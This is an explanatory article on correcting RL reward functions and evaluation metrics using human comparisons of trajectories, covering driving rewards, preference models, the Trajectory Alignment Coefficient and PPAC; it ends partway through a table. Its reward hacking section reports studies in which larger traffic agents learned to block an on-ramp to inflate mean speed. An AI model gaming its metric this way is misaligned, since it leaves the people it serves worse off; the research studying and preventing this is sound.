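# Revising evaluation metrics using human judgements of trajectories

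## Trajectories, metrics and what a mismatch is

Revising an evaluation metric with human judgements means correcting the score used to train or test an automated agent, such as a driving system or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. People compare records of what agents did and say which they think are better. If the score ranks the records differently, the designers change the score. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. But the same problem arises wherever a number is used in place of somebody's judgement.

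Nobody can write down everything they want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a score for driving might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. Designers would have to find a measurement for each of these and decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid a scratched door. In practice they settle for a few quantities that are easy to measure, and the agent learns to do well on those.

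### The basic terms

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states or observations and actions in one episode of behaviour. For a car, it might include position, speed, steering and braking from departure until arrival; for a language-model agent, it might include the text the agent received, the text it wrote and the tools it called. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Running the same policy twice usually produces different trajectories, because the rule may involve chance and so does the environment, such as the traffic around a car.

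A *metric* is a rule that gives each trajectory a number. In reinforcement learning it normally rests on a *reward function*, which scores each step, and the step scores add up to the trajectory's *return*:

G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where τ is the trajectory, r₁ the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. A single mark that a grader gives to a whole episode is a metric too, even though nobody splits it into steps. The measured quantities that enter a metric, such as distance covered or number of collisions, are its *attributes*. A *proxy* is the metric as first written, standing in for what people want but cannot state exactly.

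Many systems also discount, which means they multiply each reward by a factor such as 0.99 for every step before it arrives. This can badly distort a metric. With ten steps a second and a factor of 0.99, a reward 46 seconds away keeps 1 per cent of its value, according to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A collision a minute ahead barely affects the total. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, whatever the learning algorithm does internally, so the formula above omits it.

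### Why the order matters

A return of 5 means nothing on its own. A learning algorithm searches for policies with a higher average return, and a league table puts the system with the higher average on top. In both cases what counts is which number is larger. Multiply every return by ten and add a hundred, and nothing changes. (Add the hundred once per trajectory, though. A bonus at every step pays for long episodes and can reshuffle the order.)

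A metric must do more than rank single trajectories correctly, because a policy rarely produces one trajectory with certainty. Choosing between policies therefore means choosing between gambles, which the metric ranks by average return. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. That order looks right, but a policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Knox uses the same numbers to argue that most people would disagree with that ranking. If the designer had set the crash at −200, the three outcomes would stand in the same order, but the gamble would average −11 and rank below the parked car. The gaps between scores matter because they determine the order of the gambles.

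Knox defines a reward function as perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the human stakeholder. Muslimani and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree, the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences. The graded definition is more useful for revision because a designer wants to know whether a change helped. It also covers policies other than the best one. This matters because two metrics can rank the same policy best but order all the mediocre ones differently, and a learning agent spends much of its time following mediocre policies.

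Both definitions assume that people have such an order. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may each have a different one. If they do, somebody must decide whose order the metric should match, because comparing trajectories can't settle that.

### Four drives

A small example, which extends a pair of drives from Knox's slides, shows the two most common faults. The metric adds 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 1 point per collision.

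| Drive | What happens | Score | People's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays parked | 0 | 3rd |
| B | Covers 4 km, then crashes | 3 | 4th |
| C | Completes 5 km smoothly | 5 | 1st |
| D | Completes 5 km with three hard brakes | 5 | 2nd |

Four drives make six pairs. A *preference pair* is a pair of drives together with a person's judgement of which is better, or that they are equal. The metric agrees with people on four of the six pairs, because both rank C and D above A and B.

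A and B form a *misordered pair*, which means the metric ranks them in the opposite order from the person. People would rather the car stayed parked than drove off and crashed, but the metric scores the crash three points higher. The weights cause this, because a collision subtracts only as many points as one kilometre adds. A car that crashed at the fourth kilometre of every trip would still outscore one that never left. Knox and colleagues found the same inversion in most of the published driving rewards they could check.

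Drives C and D show a different fault in the metric, which scores them equally even though people prefer one to the other. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the metric's only attributes are distance and number of collisions, and the two drives match on both. The metric omits braking, so training on this score would never discourage a hard brake.

### Reward hacking

Ranking two trajectories in the wrong order does harm only if an agent searches for high scores and finds the behaviour that the metric overrates. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the metric but badly by the judgement of the people the agent serves. Knox and colleagues reasonably object that the term blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

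*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a clear mismatch in a traffic simulator where cars from an on-ramp try to merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous ones. The policy was rewarded for high mean speed as a proxy for short commutes. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the autonomous cars on the ramp so that nobody merged. Mean speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. Mean commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck there.

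As the networks grew, the agents switched abruptly from merging to blocking and the true objective dropped sharply, so good behaviour from a weaker agent was no evidence that the metric was sound. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five led to policies that did worse on the true objective and four did not, so a flawed metric does not necessarily cause harm.

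Mean speed was a reasonable choice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied the same kind of simulator and found that when the autonomous cars drive roughly as humans do, higher average speed goes with lower commute time. The designer pictures ordinary driving and picks a metric that tracks quality there, but training then moves the agent away from ordinary driving, to behaviour where the metric no longer tracks quality. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under some *reference policy*, an existing and acceptable way of behaving. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves people worse off than that policy did.

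An earlier definition is much stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, this omission is harmless, because no plan that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. But if the robot can act randomly, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although it is worse for the owner.

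Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If all policies are allowed, including those that act randomly, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Almost any metric that a person writes will fail that test, so finding one misordered pair is unsurprising. The importance of a mismatch depends on whether an agent is likely to reach it and how much people would mind, which is closer to what Laidlaw and colleagues measure.

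All three groups could compare the proxy with a "true" reward because they had written the true reward as a second formula. Outside a simulator nobody has that formula, so human judgements of trajectories substitute for it.

### From scores to predicted choices

Judgements come as choices and metrics as numbers, so comparing them closely takes a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depend on the difference in return:

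P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))))

This is the logistic function. Equal returns give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. For the four drives, the formula predicts that 95 people in 100 would pick the crash over the parked car, and that people would split evenly between the smooth drive and the jerky one. Fitting a reward function to judgements means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

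Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the 73 per cent probability to 88 per cent. In this model, the scale of the returns therefore affects how consistently people are predicted to choose.

That claim is an uncertain assumption about people. Knox, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, compares it with a model in which people choose by regret, roughly how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. The regret model predicts real human preferences better. For example, a viewer could approve of a car that brakes for a child even though it covers little ground in those few seconds. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, caution that the case for regret comes from short segments of behaviour, and that it is unclear whether people judge whole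 trajectories the same way. They ask people about whole trajectories and keep the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The order of work

Most practitioners already revise their metrics by trial and error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes them writing a reward function, training an agent on it, looking at what the agent does, then adjusting the function and training again. Each round requires a training run, whereas a designer with a stored set of preference pairs can check a changed metric immediately by rescoring the same trajectories.

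First, people compare drives such as A and B and record which is better. The designer then measures the disagreement by identifying and counting the pairs that the metric misorders or wrongly ties. Next, the designer revises the metric, perhaps with a heavier collision penalty and a new attribute for hard braking, or has a learning algorithm fit a correction. The revised metric is tested on *held-out judgements*, which nobody used in the revision, because any metric with enough adjustable parts can match the pairs that shaped it. The process then repeats, because an agent that trains on the new metric will behave in new ways, some of which no judge has seen; for example, a collection of ordinary merging drives would not have contained a blocked on-ramp.

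Reward learning from comparisons fits a reward function to preference pairs without starting from a written metric, so the judgements have to supply everything the designer already knew. Revision keeps the written metric and uses the judgements to correct it where it is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this approach in a method called preference-based reward repair, which learns a correction from preference pairs and adds it to the written reward.

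## Collecting human judgements that can test a metric

Drives A and B exposed a fault in the example metric because they paired a crash with a parked car. A hundred pairs of uneventful commutes would not have tested the collision penalty, however carefully people judged them. A designer therefore cannot read much into agreement between people and a metric unless someone has chosen the question, the trajectories and the judges with care.

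### What to ask

Asking a person which of two trajectories is better is simple, and each answer tests whether the metric ranks that pair the same way. But the answer doesn't show how much better the preferred trajectory is, or whether the person would accept either of them.

A full ranking gives more comparisons than judging pairs separately for the same viewing time. Somebody who ranks 12 trajectories has settled 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs after watching 12 videos. However, these pairs depend on each other, so a person who carelessly puts the best trajectory last gets 11 pairs wrong at once. Rankings also hide circular preferences, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which can show up when people judge pairs separately and are a useful warning that the person is unsure or keeps changing criteria. Muslimani and colleagues designed their agreement score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient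 (TAC), which runs from −1 to 1, to accept either a full ranking or one with some pairs missing, but it assumes that the person's order contains no circles.

Ratings, unlike comparisons, can show that a trajectory is bad regardless of the alternative. *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) describes an early crowdsourcing system that collected ratings from non-experts. They watched short online videos of a robot moving through rooms where people were talking, working or watching television, and marked stretches of each video good, neutral or bad. They might mark a stretch bad if the robot passed between a viewer and the television. But three labels can't rank two trajectories that are both rated good, and one person's "neutral" may be another's "bad". Users also gave no reasons, so the learning algorithm had to infer which activity the robot had disturbed. Asking raters for their reasons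 could help a designer find an attribute that a metric is missing.

Rankings and ratings of single outcomes can't check the gaps between scores. The safe trip, the parked car and the crash are in the same order whether a crash scores −50 or −200, so both metrics would match every comparison of outcomes. Yet only the metric that scores a crash at −200 ranks the risky policy below staying parked.

Inconsistent answers can in principle help here, because a designer with many answers to the same pair could use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the gap between the scores from how often people chose each side. That relies heavily on the model being right about people's mistakes. Asking about gambles is more direct. For example, the designer could ask whether a person would rather the car stayed parked or made a trip with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The designer then varies the chance until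 the person has no preference, and this indifference point fixes how far apart the scores should be. Muslimani and colleagues define TAC over probability distributions of trajectories, so answers about gambles can go into the same dataset as ordinary pairs. Answers about very small chances deserve less trust, since people reason badly about them.

### Which trajectories to show

Suppose a trained car never crashes. Two metrics that differ only in their collision penalty, say 1 and 1,000, would then rank its drives identically, so no number of human judgements on those drives could distinguish between them. Muslimani and colleagues warn more generally that trajectories from one region of states and actions may hide misalignment in other regions.

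They propose sampling trajectories from agents partly trained under different reward functions. For the car, a designer might write one reward that barely penalises collisions, another that penalises them severely and another that rewards speed, then train an agent on each and stop early. The first agent should sometimes crash, and the second should sometimes stay parked. Stopping early adds clumsy driving, which the metric will also have to rank correctly while a new agent learns. This takes a few short training runs. Trajectories can also come from human demonstrations or from agents that imitate them.

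The appendix to the same paper describes a narrower way of choosing the 12 trajectories in its user study. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water and the evaluation score counts the steps it spends without hunger. The researchers sorted the trajectories into low, medium and high returns and drew four from each group. This gives a good range of skill, but all the agents trained on the evaluation score, so the set is less likely to contain behaviour that a faulty metric would overrate. A designer looking for a wrong weight is probably better off training agents on several reward functions. Trajectories from the policy trained on the current metric also belong in the set, because reward hacking would show up there, ideally alongside trajectories from a reference policy.

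The two trajectories in a pair should also start from the same state. One reason is fairness to the driver, since a car that begins in heavy traffic will look worse than one on an empty road. The other reason is mathematical. Designers often add *shaping* rewards, which are bonuses for progress meant to speed up learning without changing the goal. The standard form assigns each state s a value Φ(s) and pays the agent for moving to states with higher values. In an endless, discounted task these payments cancel along the way and leave

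G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

where G′ is the return with shaping, G the return without it and s₀ the starting state. Trajectories with the same start lose the same amount, so their order survives. If the starts differ, Muslimani and colleagues prove that some choice of Φ will reverse the order, and a harmless change to the metric will look like a change in its agreement with people.

### Whole trajectories or short segments

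People can judge many short clips, and a poor verdict on a three-second clip narrows down when things went wrong. But a short clip often ends before the consequences, which people take into account even when the clip doesn't show them.

Knox compares two models of how people choose between such segments. The *summed-reward model* applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the reward that each segment collected. The *regret model* applies it to regret instead, and favours the segment with less. When actions have certain results, the regret of a segment σ is

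regret(σ) = V*(start) − (reward collected in σ + V*(end))

where V* is the highest return an agent could still collect from a given state. Flawless behaviour has a regret of 0.

Knox illustrates this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 50. In one clip, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before a crash the car can no longer avoid. In the other, the car starts in serious danger and escapes with a scrape, which was the best it could do.

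| Clip | Reward collected | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the car that is about to crash, while the regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the escape.

Knox and his co-authors recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to see which model fits real people's judgements of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught the workers the reward function in US dollars: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and a cost of 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface. Each coin added 1 and each roadblock subtracted 1. The workers drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. Removing people who misunderstood the task left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

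Because everybody had learned the same rewards, the researchers could compare each model's predictions with people's answers. They measured the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the answer people actually chose. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, where lower is better. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the actual answers. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual answers very well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, the researchers also found that people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position.

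This means that a correct metric can fail the test. The reward function in the wall example is correct, but the 50-point loss arrives a moment after the clip ends, so a tester who adds up the reward in each clip will record a misordered pair. The designer might then mistakenly add a penalty for approaching walls, and train a car that won't park in a garage.

Whole trajectories mostly avoid this. Knox shows that the two models make identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. A tester could instead keep using clips and compare people's answers with regret under the metric, but that means solving the task again, at least approximately, to find V* for each candidate metric.

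When chance affects the result, the models differ again, even for whole trajectories. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is a bad decision with a good result, and so is driving through a red light without meeting anyone. Knox suspects that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on how they are asked. If a metric scores what happened, the designer should therefore ask people explicitly to judge what happened. The designer can test attitudes to risk with explicit gambles.

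Comparing clips of equal length also hides a fault that whole trajectories can reveal. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and 2 points are then added to every step. The agent now gains a point per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. But the totals for two three-step clips both rise by 6 points, so their order stays the same. This problem arose in the delivery study, where learning a reward function under the summed-reward model gave policies worse than moving at random until the researchers added pairs in which one clip ended early.

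### Ties, noise and disagreement

A judge who has no preference but must choose one trajectory will choose more or less at random, and about half of those choices will look like misordered pairs. In the delivery study, people could therefore answer "same", which the learning algorithm treated as half a vote each way. They could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers dropped those answers. The distinction is worth copying because only "same" is a judgement about the trajectories.

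Some judges will misunderstand the task or stop paying attention. Factual questions, such as what happens when the van hits a house, are a safe way to find them. Removing people because of their preferences is riskier. Knox excluded workers who preferred hitting a sheep, which made sense because the researchers had told everybody what a sheep cost. But if researchers testing a real metric excluded people for disagreeing with it, they would remove the evidence that the metric might be wrong.

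Noisy judgements don't necessarily ruin a large dataset. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani and colleagues propose training reward models on a smooth version of TAC, and prove that the best reward function under that objective is the same for clean and noisy preferences. But this guarantee applies only to the optimum, and noise is a bigger risk for a designer with 40 judgements, because four careless answers would make up a tenth of the data.

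Real disagreement between judges is different from noise, but it looks the same once their answers are pooled. If passengers always prefer the quick drive and pedestrians always prefer the slow one, equal numbers of each produce an apparent tie, although nobody was indifferent. Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each judge's ranking is consistent. If three people rank three drives A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A sensible precaution is to record who gave each answer and compare the metric with each group separately. There is little published experience with this. Muslimani and colleagues simulated a single domain expert by ranking trajectories with the task's own evaluation score, and they leave multiple experts to future work.

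### Coaching the judges

If people don't answer the way a test assumes, the designer can change the assumption or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They taught people the rewards of the delivery game, then nudged them towards judging by either summed reward or regret.

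Some people saw the relevant number on the screen beside each segment. Others learned to calculate it, practised on sample pairs and received feedback. In one version, they then judged a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. For the rest, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target model, first for an uncoached control group and then for the coached group.

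| Method | Summed reward: control → coached | Regret: control → coached |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Different question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

The control groups' judgements matched regret better than summed reward in all four rows, which supports Knox's earlier result, although the research teams overlap and the tasks are similar. Training worked well within one game, but training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in summed reward. Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but it had a statistically significant effect only for summed reward.

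These experiments were small and included only people who understood the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 participants from the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment, which left nine or ten people per group. Closer conformity also didn't always produce better reward functions. Judgements from people trained in summed reward within the same game led to worse learned reward functions than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to weaknesses in the summed-reward model.

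One objection is that coaching shapes the evidence that the designer wanted to collect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how people express their values. They also argue that judgements are survey measurements, which depend on the interface anyway. That is a fair point, since no wording is perfectly neutral, but the participants had learned somebody else's values at the start, so the experiments can't show that coaching would leave people's own values unchanged. When the researchers asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the average was 6.3 for regret and only 4.2 for summed reward. Presumably, many answers in the summed-reward group followed the rule even though the person disagreed with it.

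Showing raters a number on the screen is clearly unsuitable for testing a metric, because the only number available would come from that metric, and raters who read it and agreed would make the metric look good whatever its faults. Telling raters whether to judge the decision or the result seems legitimate because it clarifies the question, but telling them how many minutes of delay a scratch is worth would give them the answer.

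### How many judgements

Published datasets vary widely in size. Jain and colleagues' database had 2,500 trajectories from 122 environments, Knox used 1,812 judgements, and the same-game training experiment collected 500 per group. The Hungry-Thirsty study used only 12 ranked trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether so few trajectories could be enough. They calculated TAC for 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories, then on small samples, and compared the two sets of scores. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with 10 trajectories, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Going from 12 to 25 looks worthwhile, since it also cut the variation between samples by about two thirds. However, the test used a 4 × 4 grid and a simulated expert that never made a mistake.

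The results were less encouraging on a harder task. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used TAC to screen reward functions for a racing game before training, then tested how well the score predicted preferences between the trained agents. The score was reliable only above a certain number of judgements. The full dataset had 400, but the main experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the screening probably helped little in those experiments. A designer who can collect only 40 judgements should treat a high TAC as weak evidence, and must hold some of them out of the revision for testing.

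## Measuring how far the metric and the judges disagree

One pair of trajectories is enough to show that a metric is wrong, if hardly anyone would dispute which trajectory is better. Knox and colleagues tested published driving rewards on a pair very like drives A and B. In one drive the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. They presumed, without surveying anyone, that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

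They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten for close study. Nine of the ten left out some detail of the task, such as the discount factor or what ends an episode, so they wrote to the researchers to fill the gaps. They could then estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where the safety standards of real roads don't apply. Excluding it leaves six out of eight.

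The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, uses a reward that weights collisions far less than progress. As Knox and colleagues reproduce it, the reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, a small bonus for gaining speed, penalties of up to 2 points each for straying onto the pavement or into the other lane, and a collision penalty of at most 0.00002 points. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip therefore scores about 500, while a parked car scores 0.

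An agent trained on this reward won't necessarily crash on purpose, because a crash ends the trip and loses the points for the remaining distance. The reward's flaw matters when the choice is between a risky drive and no drive.

### Indifference points

A metric can put the crash below the parked car and still tolerate far too much risk. To find out how much, take a completed trip as a third outcome and look for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

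G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(completed) − G(crash))

The metric's indifference point is the success rate p at which a policy scores the same on average as a parked car. If a completed trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, then p = 50/60, or about 0.83. Any policy that succeeds more often than that outranks the parked car, including the one that crashed on one trip in ten. If a crash returns −200 instead, p rises to 200/210, or about 0.95, and the same policy ranks below the parked car.

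Few people have a feeling for whether 0.83 is reasonable, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Here p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ended in the crash. If trips are 1 km long, a crash return of −50 gives 5.5 km per collision and a return of −200 gives 20.5 km.

One of the two rewards that passed the crash-or-parked check came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It gives 1 point for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. A car that sits still until a 20-second limit expires loses 1 point. Ignoring the small time penalty during the crossing, crossing and waiting score the same on average when the car gets across safely with probability p = (−1 + 10) / (1 + 10), or about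 0.82. Crossing therefore scores higher than waiting even for a car that crashes on one attempt in seven.

To judge the published rewards, Knox and colleagues compared the rewards' distances with the distances between police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 50 to 60 travel the furthest between collisions, and drivers aged 16 and 17 travel the shortest distance. Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate for drunk teenagers by multiplying the teenage rate by 37, a figure from research on blood alcohol. American law lets sober 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so the rates for sober and drunk teenagers give very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts.

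Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score better than one that stayed parked. These estimates involve some guesswork, such as assuming a 1 km trip where a paper gave too little information. Simulators also probably count bumps that nobody would report to the police, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

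Knox and colleagues argue that the definition of a driving task shouldn't depend on how good the agent currently is, even though the right collision penalty for training does. Under a realistic penalty, a beginner that crashes constantly would correctly learn that it shouldn't drive, and it would never improve. A designer might defend a milder penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues instead suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final metric has the right indifference point.

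The method works for other tasks that have a safe default. In a video game, for example, an agent could finish a level immediately or go after extra points and risk running out of time. The designer asks people what chance of success would justify the gamble, then compares their answer with the threshold implied by the metric.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Once people have judged many pairs, the designer needs a summary that will show whether a change to the metric helped. TAC is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation from 1945, which Muslimani and colleagues apply to a person's ordering of trajectories and the metric's ordering of the same pairs:

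TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of concordant pairs, which the metric and the person rank the same way.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they rank in opposite ways. These are the misordered pairs.
- X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the metric.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in the person's judgement.

For the four drives, the metric agrees with people on four pairs, misorders A and B, and ties C and D although people prefer C. So P = 4, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0:

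TAC = (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) = 3 / √30 ≈ 0.55

Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q) / (P + Q). A TAC of 0.5 then means agreement on three-quarters of pairs, and a TAC of 0 means agreement on half, which is what random guessing would give on average.

If the ranking includes a gamble, TAC can also detect when the gap between scores is the wrong size. Muslimani and colleagues rank the safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the policy that crashes one time in ten. With the crash at −50, the metric misorders one of the six pairs, so the TAC is 0.67. Changing the crash to −200 would raise the TAC to 1.

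Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC doesn't change when a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number α and adds a constant β at every step. The proof covers endless tasks with a discount factor γ, where the average return of any policy becomes

G′ = αG + β / (1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their order. Most driving tasks end, however, and in those tasks the added constant can still change TAC. Standard shaping leaves TAC unchanged if both items in each pair share a starting state or a distribution of starting states. Discounting can change TAC, so a designer should report the discount factor with the score.

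### Does the coefficient help people choose?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 people who had done reinforcement learning research. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid world with food and water. Participants read the rules, took a quiz and played the game. They then saw video clips of the 12 trajectories and the simulated expert's ranking, which the researchers presented as a real expert's.

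Participants repeatedly tried to pick which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. Each participant worked under three conditions. In one they saw only the reward functions, in another they also saw each function's TAC, and in the third they saw the TAC and a plot of where each function's ranking differed from the expert's. To decide which choices were correct, the researchers trained agents on every reward function, using three learning algorithms and a range of settings, and checked which function led to better performance.

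| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reported workload (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The differences from the first column are statistically significant. Without TAC, 55 per cent of participants did no better than chance. They also took about twice as long, but that difference wasn't significant, and the comparison omits the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

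Reading a reward function is a poor way to predict what an agent will learn from it. Each function in the study consisted of four numbers. In one comparison, the two functions differed only in the second, which was 0 in one and 1.5 in the other. Agents trained on them finished with average scores of 31.6 and 1.2.

However, most of the choices were between a usable reward function and a useless one. In 11 of the 12 comparisons listed, the worse function produced an average score below 2, while the better one produced about 30 or more. The study is good evidence that TAC helps practitioners reject a broken reward function, but weak evidence that it helps them choose between two decent ones. The simulated expert also made no mistakes, and nobody had to write a reward function, which practitioners did in a later study with a simulated lunar lander.

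### What the coefficient misses

TAC ignores the size of an error. In the example metric, drive B beats the parked car by 3 points because a collision subtracts only 1. Raising the penalty to 3.9 cuts that lead to 0.1 points, but the pair is still discordant and TAC stays at 0.55. Raising it to 5 puts drive B below the parked car, and TAC jumps to 5/√30, or 0.91. A designer who adjusts weights by watching TAC may therefore give up on a change in the right direction. The jumps also cause problems for learning algorithms that need a gradient, which is why the smooth version of TAC exists.

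TAC also treats every pair as equally important. Suppose one metric's only error in ranking the four drives is to put the crash above the parked car, and another's is to put the jerky drive above the smooth one. Both score 0.67, but only the first would be dangerous. A sensible precaution is to keep a short list of pairs that a metric must rank correctly, such as the crash and the parked car, and to reject any metric that gets one wrong, whatever its TAC.

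The mix of pairs also affects the score. If a designer adds 50 pairs that any metric would rank correctly, TAC rises although the metric hasn't changed. Scores from different sets of pairs therefore aren't comparable, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the metric correctly ranks trajectories that nobody ranked.

### Distances from a true reward

Researchers who know the true reward can avoid some of these problems by measuring the distance between reward functions directly. Wang, Ou and colleagues describe three such distances in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. EPIC removes the effects of shaping from both functions, then measures how well they correlate over a fixed collection of transitions, the steps from one state to the next. DARD does the same but uses only transitions that can happen, which requires knowledge of how the environment works. STARC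 generalizes both and has stronger guarantees.

These distances are useful for research in simulators, or for checking how far a revision has moved from an earlier version, but a designer without a true reward can't use them to test a metric. They can also be misleading in practice. In a simulated running task, Wang and colleagues found that STARC put a harmlessly shaped copy of the true reward further from the original than a version with a bonus for an unrelated goal. In theory, such shaping should not affect the distance.

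### Comparing rankings of policies

Wang and colleagues propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). Like TAC, it starts from preference pairs, but it uses them to build a series of policies. It assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy and all the rejected ones from one worse policy.

An algorithm first estimates, from the preferred trajectories, how valuable each action would be to somebody who then carried on like the expert. Another algorithm learns to imitate the rejected trajectories, which gives the bottom policy in the series. PPAC then improves that policy a little at a time by making the more valuable actions more likely:

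π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp(Â(s, a) / α)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, Â is the estimated advantage of that action over the policy's average action, and α controls the size of each change. If the estimates are exact, every new policy is better than the last, and the series ends at the expert. The candidate metric then scores trajectories from each policy. PPAC is the average rank correlation between the metric's ranking and the order in which the method built the policies.

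Wang and colleagues tried five reward functions on two tasks: a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and a simulated runner.

| Reward function | Door: TAC | Door: PPAC | Runner: TAC | Runner: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
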